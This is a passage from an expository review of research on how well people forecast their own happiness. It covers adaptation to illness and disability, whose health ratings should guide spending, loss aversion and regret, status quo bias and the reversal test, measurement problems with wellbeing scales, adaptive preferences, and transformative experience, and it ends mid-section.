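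These results are less encouraging than those for dialysis. People may adapt better to dialysis than to some disabilities, or the dialysis study may have missed a drop in patients' mood because it had no earlier record of it.

According to Loewenstein and colleagues, people adapt less easily when they don't know whether a situation is permanent or are frequently reminded of it. Chronic pain is a constant reminder, and Coleman cites a study in which people with chronic pain were less satisfied with their lives than people with severe physical impairments. In another study Coleman describes, people with a reversible ostomy (a surgical opening in the abdomen for bodily waste) were less satisfied with their lives than people with a permanent one. Perhaps people find it harder to adapt to a condition they hope will end, although the two groups may also have had different illnesses.

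Outsiders may misjudge mental illness more than any other condition. Greene, Sturm and Evelo found that people expected others to adapt better to depression than to paraplegia, but Coleman reads the evidence as showing the opposite. A person can stop thinking about her wheelchair for an afternoon, but low mood is itself a symptom of depression, so someone with depression can hardly get used to it and feel fine.

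Outsiders can rank conditions in the wrong order because they misjudge some more than others. ISPOR's *Differences Between Patients' And General Population's Measures Of Quality Of Life* (2014) reported that the gap between public and patient ratings depends on the health problem, and *Self-valuation and societal valuations of health state differ with disease severity*, a postal survey of people with three chronic conditions, found that it also depends on how ill people are. In an invented example, outsiders rate life with paraplegia at 0.5 and life with severe depression at 0.6, while people living with these conditions report 0.7 and 0.4. Preventing a year of paraplegia then gains more QALYs than preventing a year of depression by the outsiders' ratings (0.5 against 0.4), but half as many by the patients' ratings (0.3 against 0.6).

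Some people even expect too much adaptation. Peeters, Smith and colleagues asked people with new disabilities how their wellbeing would change. The participants expected it to improve significantly, but later reported little improvement.

### Trying to correct the forecasts

Healthy people might underestimate how good life with a disability is because they think only about the disability (the focusing illusion), or because they don't realise that their feelings about it would fade. Researchers have tried to tell these explanations apart by prompting people to think about what they may have left out.

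Ubel, Loewenstein and colleagues (2001), in *Do Nonpatients Underestimate the Quality of Life Associated with Chronic Health Conditions*, tested the first explanation, the focusing illusion, in three experiments. They asked members of the public to consider how paraplegia, a below-the-knee amputation or partial blindness would affect many parts of their lives, and then to rate life with the condition. If the focusing illusion caused the low ratings, this broader view should have raised them. Ratings rose significantly in only one of ten versions of the questionnaire, and then only slightly. Loewenstein and colleagues report that a wide range of such exercises lowered people's ratings.

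This is weaker evidence against the focusing illusion than it seems. Football fans made more moderate predictions after answering questions about an ordinary day, with no mention of the game. In the disability exercises, people considered how the condition would affect each part of life, which may have led them to think of losses that hadn't occurred to them. Someone who had pictured only the difficulty of walking might then picture trouble at work, on holiday and with her children. An exercise that left out the disability would be a fairer test.

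Ubel, Jepson and Loewenstein (2005) compared the two approaches in *Disability and Sunshine*, and thinking about adaptation worked better. Loewenstein and Ubel (2008) describe the adaptation exercise in *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility*. People recalled good and bad events from their own past. They considered whether their feelings had grown stronger or weaker over time, and whether the long-term effect had been larger or smaller than they would have predicted. Afterwards they gave life with paraplegia or an amputation higher ratings on a scale from 0 to 100.

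The exercise suggests that failing to think about adaptation is at least part of the cause. But some people may have raised their ratings because the exercise hinted at the answer the researchers expected. The exercise could also make people too optimistic about chronic pain.

In a later experiment, the adaptation exercise did not significantly change what people said they would sacrifice to avoid paraplegia, colostomy, amputation or chronic pain, on either of two measures. Half the participants said how much of their remaining life they would give up to spend the rest in full health (a time trade-off). The others said what risk of death they would accept for a cure (a standard gamble).

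Loewenstein and Ubel conclude that people want to avoid disability for reasons other than mood, such as being able to do a wide range of things. Patients' own choices fit this view. People with a colostomy, whose moods were similar to other people's, were typically willing to give up 18 of 120 remaining months to live without it, which implies a rating of 102/120, or 0.85. Many dialysis patients said they would give up more than half their remaining years for working kidneys.

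But a patient who makes this trade is also predicting how she would feel in a healthy life she no longer has. The patients in the mood study overestimated how happy they would have been without kidney disease, and a patient with the same belief would give up too many years for a cure. Her answer may therefore reflect both a mistake about mood and the things she values besides mood, and a time trade-off can't separate them.

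### Whose ratings should health services use?

The main argument for using patients' ratings is that patients know what the illness is like. Members of the public have only a description, often a very short one. One widely used questionnaire, the EQ-5D, covers only mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression. *Focusing illusion, adaptation and EQ-5D*, a chapter of a Leiden thesis, points out that the questionnaire's designers meant it to accompany more detailed measures, but researchers now use it as a full description of a person's health.

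The best argument for using the public's ratings is that citizens fund a public health service through their taxes, and any of them may need it one day. They are buying a kind of insurance before knowing which illness they will get, so their preferences should determine what it covers. This argument doesn't require the public's ratings to be more accurate than patients'.

Helgesson, Ernstsson and colleagues (2020), in *Whom should we ask?*, examined the arguments in 82 articles and replied that this confuses how bad an illness is with who should decide how to spend public money. They argued that citizens could set the priorities while relying on patients to tell them what each illness is like. They also rejected the idea that the public's ratings express the values of society as a whole, because surveys ask each person to imagine being ill and researchers then average the answers.

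A stronger objection to patients' ratings is that some forms of adaptation hide a real loss. Patients may have lowered their hopes or forgotten what full health allowed them to do. People who have recovered from an illness generally rate it as worse than current patients do, perhaps because current patients have forgotten what they are missing. But former patients can be wrong too, as the transplant patients were when they looked back. It also seems unfair if people who work hard to adjust to an illness make its treatment look less worthwhile by doing so.

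Helgesson and colleagues conclude that patients are a more accurate source overall than the public, though not flawless. When their review appeared in 2020, health agencies disagreed about whose ratings to use. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the health service in England and Wales, recommended the public's valuations of described illnesses, while Sweden's Dental and Pharmaceutical Benefits Agency preferred ratings from people who had the condition.

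Loewenstein and Ubel propose a compromise in which a random sample of the public would learn how patients feel from day to day, discuss what else matters, and then recommend policies. Citizens would still decide, but with better information. This would work only if they believed the information and could use it, and Loewenstein and Ubel admit that no one has found a way to make a person without a colostomy appreciate what it is like to have got used to one.

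## Overpredicting regret and loss, and the pull toward the status quo

People who imagine life with a colostomy think about what it would take away. People may also focus on losses when they imagine changes that could benefit them. Suppose another hospital offers a nurse a job. If she moved, she would gain things worth 4 points, such as better hours, and lose things worth 3 points, such as time with her old colleagues. If she expects a loss to hurt twice as much as an equal gain would please her, she values the move at 4 − 2 × 3 = −2 and turns it down. But if losses would actually hurt only 1.2 times as much, the move was worth 4 − 1.2 × 3 = 0.4, and she should have taken the job.

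She may also expect to blame herself if she moves and regrets it. Staying in a dull job is less likely to feel like her own mistake, because she only kept doing what she was already doing. So her present job has two advantages unrelated to how good it is. Status quo bias means favouring an arrangement just because it is the present one.

### Losing a small gamble

Most people refuse a 50-50 bet unless they could win about twice as much as they could lose. This reluctance, known as loss aversion, would be sensible if losing $100 felt about as bad as winning $200 felt good. *Loss Aversion Is an Affective Forecasting Error* (Kermer, Driver-Linn and colleagues, 2006) tested whether losses feel as bad as people expect.

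In one experiment, 51 students received $5 each and were told that a coin toss would either win them another $5 or cost them $3. The bet is worth $1 on average, but in a separate group, 16 of 21 people said they would not take it. Before the toss, the 51 students predicted how they would feel immediately afterwards and ten minutes later. They expected losing $3 to affect them more than winning $5. The winners felt about as good as they had predicted, but at both times the losers felt much better than predicted (an effect size of 1.18).

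Some of the students also predicted what they would be thinking about after ten minutes. Among the 12 who lost, disappointment appeared in 63 per cent of the predictions but only 29 per cent of the later reports. The thought that they were still $2 ahead appeared in 42 per cent of the predictions and 75 per cent of the reports.

In the other experiment, 54 people either played a guessing game that left them $4 up or $4 down, or watched the game and predicted how they would have felt. The watchers expected a loss to affect their feelings more than a gain. Among the players, winners were no happier than losers, but with only about 25 players, the experiment could have missed a modest difference.

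The losers could tell themselves that the $5 gift still left them ahead, which someone who loses her own savings can't do. Kermer and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that the students knew about the gift when they made their predictions and still didn't foresee how much it would console them, which is another example of immune neglect. They also accept that large losses may hurt more than equal gains please, and claim only that people exaggerate the difference. For large losses, they rely on earlier studies of events such as losing a job.

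A review by Sokol-Hessner and Rutledge (2018) reports that people's happiness after winning or losing is unrelated to how loss averse they were when they chose. So a person who refuses a bet would not necessarily take the loss badly.

### Narrowly missing a prize

People expect to feel more regret when they only just miss something, because they can easily picture having got it. *Looking forward to looking backward* (Gilbert, Morewedge and colleagues, 2004) tested this with a contest based on the television show The Price Is Right. Students arranged household products by price in two different ways, then entered one of the arrangements for a chance to win a $40 shirt. Some predicted that they would feel more regret after a narrow miss, where the arrangement they had rejected was correct, than if both were wrong. Students who actually lost felt no more regret after a narrow miss than after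 a clear one.

Subway passengers who had just missed a train also reported no more regret than those who had missed it by a wide margin, although passengers expected a near miss to cause more. According to Innovations Report's *Regrets, we've really had a few*, passengers expected to blame themselves for a near miss but actually blamed things like badly posted subway maps.

Fernandez-Duque and Landers (2008), in *Feeling more regret than I would have imagined*, got the opposite result with a similar contest for $10. Students who narrowly lost reported regret of 145.5 on a scale from 0 to 225, while those who imagined narrowly losing predicted 104.4. The regret also seems to have affected the losers' behaviour. In a card game straight afterwards, 78 per cent of them declined to risk turning an extra card, compared with 33 per cent of those who had only imagined narrowly losing.

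Fernandez-Duque and Landers think the consolation prize explains the difference. The losers in the 2004 contest got a sticker worth about $1 and rated their regret three minutes after hearing the result. The losers in 2008 got nothing and rated their regret immediately, so they had less to console themselves with and less time to do it.

However, the 2008 analysis left out 12 of the 30 students in the narrow-loss group because they didn't believe something they had been told, for instance that the game was fair. Those 12 had reported much less regret, averaging 95, and including them would lower the group's average to about 125. Deciding that a game was rigged can also help people stop blaming themselves for losing, so some of the excluded students may have been coping in the way that forecasters fail to foresee.

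Sevdalis and Harvey (2007) also found mixed results in *Biased Forecasting of Postdecisional Affect*. People overpredicted their regret after a failed negotiation, but slightly underpredicted it after getting a better mark than they had expected. The evidence that people overpredict regret is therefore weaker than the evidence that they overpredict unhappiness after a loss, and whether they overpredict regret seems to depend on whether they can find an excuse.

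These experiments also compared near misses with clear ones, whereas the nurse is comparing moving with staying. The link is that people expect to regret a bad choice more when it was unusual, since they can easily imagine having done the normal thing, which for most people is to carry on as before.

### What ownership does to a mug

*Egocentric Empathy Gaps Between Owners and Buyers* (Van Boven, Dunning and Loewenstein, 2000) compared people who owned a mug with people who could buy one. On average, owners asked for $6.37 and buyers offered $1.85. Each group also thought the other's valuation was closer to its own than it really was, so owners overestimated what buyers would pay and buyers underestimated what owners would want.

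The gap in prices may have causes other than attachment. An owner may ask for what she thinks a shop would charge, while a buyer hopes for a bargain. Frederick (2012), in *Overestimating others' willingness to pay*, found that people generally overestimate how much others will pay for things. That could explain the owners' mistake about buyers, but not the buyers' mistake about owners.

*A Bias in the Prediction of Tastes* (Loewenstein and Adler, 1995) provides better evidence that people fail to foresee attachment. In two experiments, people who did not have an object underestimated how much they would value it once they owned it. This is projection bias about ownership rather than hunger.

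It matters for the nurse because she knows how fond she is of her colleagues but leaves out how fond she would become of the new ones. If she had started at the other hospital, moving to her present one would gain her 3 points and lose her 4, which she would value at 3 − 2 × 4 = −5. So she would turn down the move whichever hospital she started at.

### Choices that people cannot undo

People also grow fonder of something when they know they can't exchange it. Gilbert and Ebert (2002), in *Decisions and Revisions*, taught students to develop photographs, then had each keep one of two prints and give up the other. Some could swap the prints over the next few days and some could not. Days later, those who could not swap had come to prefer their print more strongly than those who could. Other students, who only predicted how they would feel, expected the chance to swap to make no difference.

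The students knew before they chose a print whether they could swap it, so those who couldn't may have chosen more carefully. To avoid this problem, a second experiment had students pick one of two art posters to take home and only then told them whether they could exchange it within a month. Fifteen minutes later, students who had to keep their poster ranked it higher than before, but those who could exchange it did not. Forecasters again expected no difference. When Gilbert and Ebert described the two versions of this experiment to 89 other students, 66 per cent said they would rather be in the version that allowed exchanges, where people ended up less satisfied.

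The main result in each experiment depends on fewer than 30 people and barely reached statistical significance. If the finding holds more widely, it gives the status quo another advantage. People have had years to accept the parts of their lives they can't change, but they haven't begun to accept a life they are only considering. They may also reject a change because it would be permanent, without realising that its permanence would help them accept it.

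But growing to like something doesn't show that it was the better choice, because the students would presumably have grown fonder of whichever poster they had to keep.

### Letting a coin decide

If someone is evenly torn between staying and changing, and her forecasts are right on average, she should be equally well off either way. If she overestimates how much a change will hurt, a push towards changing should leave her better off. Levitt (2020), in *Heads or Tails*, gave people such a push through a website where those struggling with a decision could toss a virtual coin that told them either to make the change or not to. They made 22,511 usable tosses, including 2,186 about quitting a job and 1,686 about ending a relationship. Levitt surveyed them two and six months later.

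For important decisions, people whom the coin told to change were about 11 percentage points more likely to do so. Levitt compared everyone the coin told to change with everyone it told to stay, because only chance separated those two groups, whereas people who leave a job, for example, may differ in many other ways from people who stay. His results imply that after six months the group told to change was about 0.24 points happier on a 10-point scale. If the coin affected happiness only through the roughly 11 per cent of decisions it changed, the gain for each person it swayed was 0.24 / 0.112, or about 2.15 points.

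That effect is very large but imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.9 to 3.4 points. The estimate after two months was only 0.55 and could have been due to chance. For less important decisions, such as whether to go on a diet, Levitt found no effect on happiness at either time. The six-month figure for quitting a job was 5.2 points, more than half the scale, which is hard to believe.

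The participants were unusual in that most came through the Freakonomics podcast and blog, they tended to be young, male and highly educated, and they were willing to let a coin help settle decisions such as whether to leave a partner. Many also failed to answer the later surveys. Levitt checked some of this by asking friends and relatives what had happened. For important decisions, 75 per cent of participants whose friend said they had followed the coin answered the six-month survey, compared with 68 per cent of those whose friend said they hadn't. Levitt estimates that this difference in response rates accounts for 25 to 30 per cent of the coin's apparent influence on important decisions at six months. The difference could bias the happiness estimate in either direction.

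People who have left a job may also persuade themselves that they are happier. There was no sign of exaggeration, since friends rated people who had made a change as happier by about as much as those people reported. But there were too few ratings from friends to repeat the comparison between people who tossed heads and people who tossed tails.

The experiment is good evidence that people like these were too cautious, but weaker evidence of how much they lost by it. It doesn't show that mistaken forecasts caused their caution, because Levitt did not compare the happiness people expected with the happiness they later reported. Someone can put off a breakup because she dreads the conversation, even if she correctly predicts that she will be happier in six months. These people were also all close to making a change already. Contented people who left their jobs because of a coin toss might have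 been miserable.

### Waking up from the experience machine

Philosophers have had a similar argument about a much stranger choice. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked. Someone in it might believe she was writing a great novel while floating in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain. Nozick thought most people would refuse to plug in, and that their refusal showed they care about more than how their lives feel from the inside.

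They might also refuse because plugging in would mean giving up the life they have. Felipe De Brigard tested this in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010) by reversing the choice. He asked students to imagine learning that their whole life so far had taken place in such a machine, and that they could now leave. When he told them nothing about their real life, 46 per cent chose to stay. When he told them that they were really a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, 50 per cent stayed, and when he told them they were in a maximum-security prison, 87 per cent did.

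If people cared about reality above everything else, nearly all of De Brigard's students should have chosen to leave the machine. But status quo bias can't be the whole explanation either. In a 2014 study by Dan Weijers, about 84 per cent of students refused to plug in when asked Nozick's original question. If they had refused only because they preferred the life they already had, a similar share of De Brigard's students should have stayed in the machine when they knew nothing about the alternative. Only 46 per cent did, so contact with reality seems to have mattered to many of them.

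Weijers also tried to remove the status quo. He asked students to choose for a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and slightly more than half chose the machine. However, people may allow a stranger comforts they would refuse for themselves. The students were also forecasting, since none of them had been in a machine.

### The reversal test

In *The Reversal Test* (2006), the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a way to detect status quo bias about anything that can be increased or decreased. Someone who thinks that increasing it would be bad, and that decreasing it would also be bad, is claiming that the present level is about the best available. She owes an explanation of why. If she can't give one, status quo bias is a likely reason for her view.

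Their main example was human intelligence. Many people who oppose raising it would also oppose lowering it, yet there is no obvious reason why the present average should be ideal. Similarly, someone who thinks it would be bad for people to work either 10 hours more or 10 hours less a week needs a reason to think that today's hours are about right. There may well be one, since shorter hours could leave too much undone and longer hours could exhaust people.

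Bostrom and Ord added a double reversal test to answer the objection that any change is disruptive, whichever way it goes. Suppose a chemical in the water supply is about to lower everyone's intelligence, and a permanent treatment could raise it by just enough to cancel the effect. Most people would want the treatment. Years later the chemical disappears, so everyone who has had the treatment will become cleverer than people are today. If someone who originally opposed raising intelligence would not now take something to bring hers back down, she was probably not objecting to the higher intelligence itself.

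A developer could use the same idea with societies A and B. One group of raters would imagine living in B, where most adults have jobs, and say whether they would move to A, where machines do nearly all the work. Another group would imagine having grown up in A and say whether they would move to B. If most people in both groups wanted to stay where they were, their answers would depend on the starting point, and the developer shouldn't use either group's answers to decide which society is better. The test would probably miss some of the bias, because raters who only imagine having grown up in A lack the attachments of someone who did.

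### Reasons to stay put

Failing the reversal test doesn't prove bias, because a person can have good reasons to resist change in both directions. Bostrom and Ord discuss several, including the losses that the change itself would cause. If the nurse had to sell her house to take the other job, she could reasonably refuse the move from either hospital. A developer who wants to know which society is better to live in could ask raters to suppose that the transition is over. If the question is whether people should move from B to A, the developer has to count the transition, including the years in which some people have lost their jobs and the new incomes have not yet arrived.

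Irreversibility is a stronger reason for caution. Gilbert and Ebert accept that being able to change one's mind is valuable when the consequences are unclear and a mistake could be dreadful. Choosing a bad poster does little harm, but a society that dismantled its workplaces and training colleges might not be able to rebuild them if life in A went badly. Its residents might also get used to their situation instead of trying to fix it. And a long-standing arrangement may work for reasons nobody fully understands.

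Attachment can also be a good reason. The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued in *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011) that people have reason to keep existing valuable things even when they could replace them with something somewhat better. A parent who would not exchange her child for a more talented one is not mispredicting how she would feel afterward. A nurse who stays because she cares about these particular colleagues may be reasoning the same way. She could predict perfectly how quickly she would get over leaving them and still decide to stay.

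## Whether lived wellbeing is the right standard of error

Most forecasting studies check a person's prediction against their later report of how they felt. This is fair if the report measures the feeling they were predicting. An observer who cared only about how happy the nurse would have been in the other job might also call her decision to stay a mistake, even if she had predicted her feelings perfectly. To do so, the observer has to assume that she was choosing for the sake of that happiness.

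### Adding up moments

Kahneman and colleagues give an exact account of what the right answer would be. They start from a record of how good or bad each moment feels, with zero for moments that are neither, and ask when this record is enough to rank one stretch of life above another. They set three conditions. Adding a neutral stretch must change nothing. Improving a moment must never make the whole worse. And replacing one part with a better part must improve the whole, whatever comes before or after it. If these hold, the better stretch is the one with the larger value of

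U = ∫ v(u(t)) dt

Here u(t) is the feeling at time t, and v converts ratings into amounts that can be added. The function v never falls as the rating rises, and is zero when the rating is zero.

The conversion matters because ratings may only rank moments. Suppose a hiker rates one hour of a four-hour walk at 8 and the other three at 0, and rates all four hours of another walk at 3. Adding the ratings gives 8 for the first walk and 12 for the second. But if an 8 is worth 20 and a 3 is worth 3, the first walk is better, with a total of 20 against 12. Adding unconverted ratings is justified only on the further condition that an extra point for an hour is worth the same anywhere on the scale.

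The condition about replacing parts is easy to doubt. Kahneman and colleagues accept that it fails for activities, since whether a strenuous walk is better than an afternoon with a book depends on whether the morning was spent playing tennis or working at a computer. They reply that the afternoon's feelings already reflect the morning, so counting feelings is enough. This accounts for tiredness, but not for the order of good and bad periods in a life. A life that goes from misery to joy gets the same total as one with the same moments in reverse, and the philosopher David Velleman argued in *Well-Being and Time* (1991) that the first may be the better life.

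Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, also sees philosophical problems with this condition and with treating all times alike. *Back to Kahneman* argues that episodes fully independent of the rest of a person's life may be hard to find. A dental appointment probably comes close, but ten years in society A would not, because people judge such years partly by what they led to.

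### Moments, memories and life satisfaction

Instead of measuring this total, many studies ask people at the end of a period how it was, or how satisfied they are with their lives. The answers can differ from what people reported during the period.

In an experiment by Kahneman and colleagues, 32 people held a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed by one degree. The extra 30 seconds were still unpleasant, but when participants had to repeat one of the trials, 69 per cent chose the longer one. They seem to have compared their memories of the two trials, each based mainly on the worst moment and the last. These episodes were short and contained nothing pleasant, so the memory of a whole year may work differently.

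Suppose a doctor expects a year at a remote clinic to be a 6 out of 10. During the year, her phone prompts her at random times to rate how she feels, and her ratings average 5 because many of her hours are tiring or dull. At the end, she rates the year a 6 looking back, and her satisfaction with her life an 8 because she is proud of the work. Her forecast was one point too high compared with her ratings during the year, correct compared with her rating afterward, and two points too low compared with her life satisfaction. Real forecasts can also be accurate by one measure and inaccurate by another. In a diary study by Moeck and colleagues, predictions of the next day's negative feelings matched evening recall but not reports in the moment.

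Which of the doctor's three numbers is the right test depends on what she was predicting. If she was predicting how her hours would feel, it is the average of how she felt from moment to moment. If she was predicting whether she would be glad to be living that way, her life satisfaction is closer to the right test.

### Whether a patient's 7 means an outsider's 7

Adding up moments also requires people to use the rating scale the same way throughout. Kahneman and colleagues expect this to fail when the situations differ radically, as with someone's experiences as a baby and as an adult. Serious illness may be another such case. *Pooling Time Series Based on Slightly Different Questions About the Same Topic* retells the case of a person who rated their chronic pain 7 out of 10. After a more painful kidney stone, the same person rated the chronic pain 5, although it had not changed.

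Scale recalibration is a change in how people use a rating scale, whereas in adaptation the feeling itself changes. If patients recalibrate, that explains some of the gap between their ratings and the public's, and the public's forecasts are more accurate than they appear.

Lacey, Fagerlin and colleagues (2008), in *Are They Really That Happy?*, tested whether patients simply use higher numbers when they rate quality of life. They asked 265 people with lung disease, 366 with diabetes and 456 with neither to rate the quality of life in 25 situations, which ranged from having dandruff to being paralysed from the neck down and included both diseases. The three groups gave similar ratings on average across the whole list, but patients placed their own disease higher in the order than people with neither disease did. Lung patients did not do this for diabetes, and diabetes patients did not do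 it for lung disease. If patients had simply used higher numbers, they would have rated everything higher, and their own disease would have kept its place in the order.

That is good evidence against a general shift in how patients use the scale. But a patient might judge only her own disease by a gentler standard, such as "good for someone with my lungs", which would raise that disease's rank as well as its rating.

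The test also covers only part of the gap for lung disease. People with neither disease rated a described case of lung disease at 54.4 out of 100, while patients who said their own case was similar rated their own lives at 72.3. But Lacey and colleagues' statistics imply that lung patients rated the described case only about 3 points higher than people with neither disease did. So most of the 18-point gap is between rating an illness and rating a life that includes it. The test doesn't cover that part because participants did not rank their own lives against the 25 situations.

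*Effect of Assessment Method on the Discrepancy between Judgments of Health Disorders* (2002) reports three web experiments on common disorders such as acne and arthritis. People who had a disorder tended to rate it as less severe than people who did not. If this gap arose only because the two groups were comparing the disorder with different things, more precise reference points should have narrowed it. The gap was, if anything, larger with more precise reference points, though its size and even its direction varied between disorders.

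Other experiments have found recalibration. In *What is perfect health to an 85-year-old?* (2005), 1,015 older Americans rated their health from 0 to 100. Their average was 73 when 100 meant "perfect health" and also 73 when it meant perfect health "for someone your age", but only 66 when it meant perfect health "for a 20-year-old". Many had apparently allowed for their age without being asked to. In *Reference bias*, 151 patients raised their own health ratings by an average of 4.5 points out of 100 after reading descriptions of extreme health states, although their health had not changed. Shifts of this size could account for part, but not most, of an 18-point gap.

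Recalibration is an even less likely explanation for the dialysis study, in which healthy people predicted an unpleasant mood and patients reported a pleasant one. Kahneman and colleagues argue that the neutral point between the two is especially suitable for comparing people, much as everyone can recognise water that feels neither hot nor cold. Recalibration alone could produce the study's result only if patients were calling unpleasant moods pleasant.

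Comparisons between people have a similar problem even when nobody is ill. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, asked about 3,350 online workers questions designed to have the same objective answer for everyone, and found substantial differences in how they used the scale. The same person may also use the scale differently over time. Kaiser (2021), in *Using memories to assess the intrapersonal comparability of wellbeing reports*, found in data from a long-running British survey that unemployment and widowhood appear to strongly affect how people use it.

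Even someone who never recalibrates may treat the step from 6 to 7 as smaller than the step from 9 to 10. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2025) found mild unevenness of this kind in experiments, then recalculated more than 40,000 estimates from over 80 economics papers to test whether it changed the results. The direction of the effects mostly held, but their relative sizes were unreliable. Forecasting studies use similar scales and probably have the same weakness. The claim that patients are happier than outsiders expect is therefore safer than the claim that outsiders exaggerate the harm of one illness twice as much as that of another.

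### Contentment and lowered expectations

Even if the scales do match and patients are as content as they say, some philosophers would object to using their contentment as the standard, because people who can't have something may stop wanting it without noticing why. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster called the result an adaptive preference and distinguished it from deliberately training oneself to want less.

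In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), the economist Amartya Sen described a survey carried out near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5 per cent of the widows did, although widows were among the most deprived people in the region. The widows may have felt content with poor health or had a lower standard for calling health good. Either way, a government that used these answers to decide where to send doctors would have sent them to the wrong people.

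Martha Nussbaum gave a similar example in *Women and Human Development* (2000). Malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh who had no reliable clean water did not think of their condition as unhealthy until a government programme taught them otherwise. Sen and Nussbaum both argue that a society should look at what people are able to do and be, as well as how satisfied they are.

If they are right, an outsider can misjudge how people feel and still notice something that matters. A rater who expects people in society A to be miserable may be wrong about their mood. But if the residents are cheerful partly because they have stopped hoping for any say in how the machines are run, her low rating also reflects a real loss.

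Outsiders can misuse this argument to dismiss anyone who is happier than they think she should be. In *Disability and Adaptive Preference* (2009), the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes objected to its use against disabled people. Someone who dismisses a disabled woman's satisfaction as mere adaptation has already assumed that her disability makes her life worse, when her testimony is some of the best evidence on that question. Outsiders have also adapted to their own circumstances, so a person who has always been able to walk may overrate walking because her life is built around it.

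One partial test is whether people still want the missing thing when they could have it. The people with a colostomy who would give up part of their remaining lives to be rid of it still wanted full health, which a survey of mood alone would have missed. The test works less well for someone who has never known the alternative, as Nussbaum's example shows. *Response shifting*, a review of 14 interview-based studies, also found that some patients lowered their expectations to avoid disappointment, which sounds more like sensible coping than like the fox's self-deception.

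### Choosing the less happy option

People can also knowingly want something other than happiness. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) gave 2,699 people imaginary choices between options such as two jobs. One job paid $80,000 a year and left time for seven and a half hours of sleep, while the other paid $140,000 but left time for only six. Most participants said both which option they would choose and which would make them happier or more satisfied with life.

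The two answers agreed 83 per cent of the time, but the disagreements mostly went one way. Among patients in a Denver doctor's waiting room, 12 per cent expected to be happier with more sleep but would take the money, and only 1 per cent did the reverse. The gap was wider for some of the decisions students described as important in their own lives. When Cornell students chose between following their interests and a more practical career, 35 per cent of those who expected a difference in happiness would take the practical career despite expecting to be less happy in it.

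The students also compared the options on 11 other aspects of life. A sense of purpose, control over one's life, the family's happiness and social status all helped to predict what they would choose, even after accounting for their own happiness. But their own happiness was by far the best predictor. It explained 38 per cent of the variation in choices by itself, and adding the other 11 aspects raised this only to 41 per cent.

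Asked about any cases where they had chosen the option they expected to make them less happy, only 7 per cent of the students said it was a mistake, but 23 per cent thought they would regret it. Weak willpower doesn't explain the results either, because they were much the same when Benjamin and colleagues asked what people would want themselves to choose instead of what they would choose. The choices were all hypothetical, though, and asking about choice and happiness side by side may have encouraged people to answer the two questions differently. When separate groups answered them, the average difference fell from 10.8 percentage points to 7.4.

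The results for money are harder to interpret. In all seven scenarios where people weighed money against something else, they favoured money more when choosing than when predicting their happiness. The psychologist Christopher Hsee and colleagues treat choices like these as errors, in which people give too much weight to things they can count. But someone might want the money for her children, or to feel secure, and then her choice may not be an error. Benjamin and colleagues don't take a side, and their data can't show which interpretation is right.

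They also tried a few questions about whole societies. Students said whether they would choose to be born in 1950 or 1990, and which would make them happier. Most picked 1990 for both. Among those whose answers conflicted, more chose 1990 while expecting to be happier if born in 1950 than the other way round. Similarly, more people chose a world in which women had gained political and economic freedoms while expecting to be happier without those freedoms than the reverse. If a developer adjusted these students' choices to match the happiness they expected, the value model would lose something the students had deliberately taken into account.

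Choices are also flawed evidence of what people want. *Welfare and the Act of Choosing* gives the example of Norma, who would split a sum of money equally if the decision were hers, but would prefer that someone else decide to give her all of it. Her choice reflects how it feels to be responsible for the outcome, as well as which outcome she wants. The same may be true when a rater picks a society on everyone's behalf.

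### Mistake, question or value

Suppose a rater predicts that life in society A would be a 4 out of 10, and people who later live there report 7. If her prediction and their reports are both about how an ordinary day feels, and they use the scale the same way, she has made a mistake and would presumably want to know about it. Kahneman and colleagues mention unpublished experiments in which people saw the pain of a short trial and a longer one together, and almost all chose the short one. People drop their preference for the longer cold-water trial once they can see what they are choosing, which is a good reason to call that preference a mistake.

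But her 4 and the residents' 7 could both be right if she was rating having no job and they were rating their lives as a whole.

Or she may accept that people in A would be happy and still prefer B, because she thinks nobody should depend so heavily on whoever owns the machines. In that case the residents' happiness does not prove her wrong. Someone could argue that she cares too much about independence, but measuring the residents' mood will not resolve that disagreement about values.

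A developer can begin to separate these cases before anyone lives in A, by asking her to suppose that its residents would report 7 and then choose again. If she switches to A, her first answer depended at least partly on a forecast. If she stays with B, she may care about something besides how life feels, or she may not believe that A's residents would report 7.

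## Experiences that change what a person values

Suppose a developer tells the rater that people in society A are happy, and she believes it. She may still hesitate, because living there might have changed what those people want from life. The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that many of life's biggest choices raise this problem, and that nobody can know what the new life would feel like before living it.

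### Becoming a vampire or a parent

In a talk about the book *The Transformative Experience*, Paul (2014) imagined that you have one chance to become a vampire, a modern one that drinks only the blood of humanely farmed animals. Vampires are immortal, fast and strong. All your friends and relatives have become vampires, and they tell you it is the best thing ever.

Her real-life example is having a first child. Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, considers a woman who decides by asking what each life would be like for her. Her argument, with the book's point about changing preferences added as step 5, goes like this:

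1. To choose rationally, the woman estimates how good each possible outcome would be and how likely it is, then picks the option with the highest expected value.
2. The value of having a child depends mainly on what it would be like for her to have one.
3. Nothing she has lived through is similar enough to tell her what that would be like.
4. So she can't put even a rough value on having a child.
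5. Having the child may also change her core preferences, so she might value the outcome differently afterwards.
6. Her calculation therefore lacks an input, and she can't rationally choose either to have a child or to stay childless on this basis.

For step 3, Paul borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary is a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. She knows every scientific fact about colour, but she still learns something when she first sees red. Paul adds that Mary can't know beforehand whether red will delight or frighten her. Paul thinks a future parent has the same problem, and that babysitting doesn't solve it because caring for someone else's child is too different from having one's own.

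Decision theorists have rules for choosing under ignorance, such as picking the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Paul replies that a person still has to assign values to the outcomes to use these rules. A person who has never tasted Vegemite, an Australian spread that some people love and others find disgusting, doesn't know how bad the worst taste would be.

### Not knowing and changing

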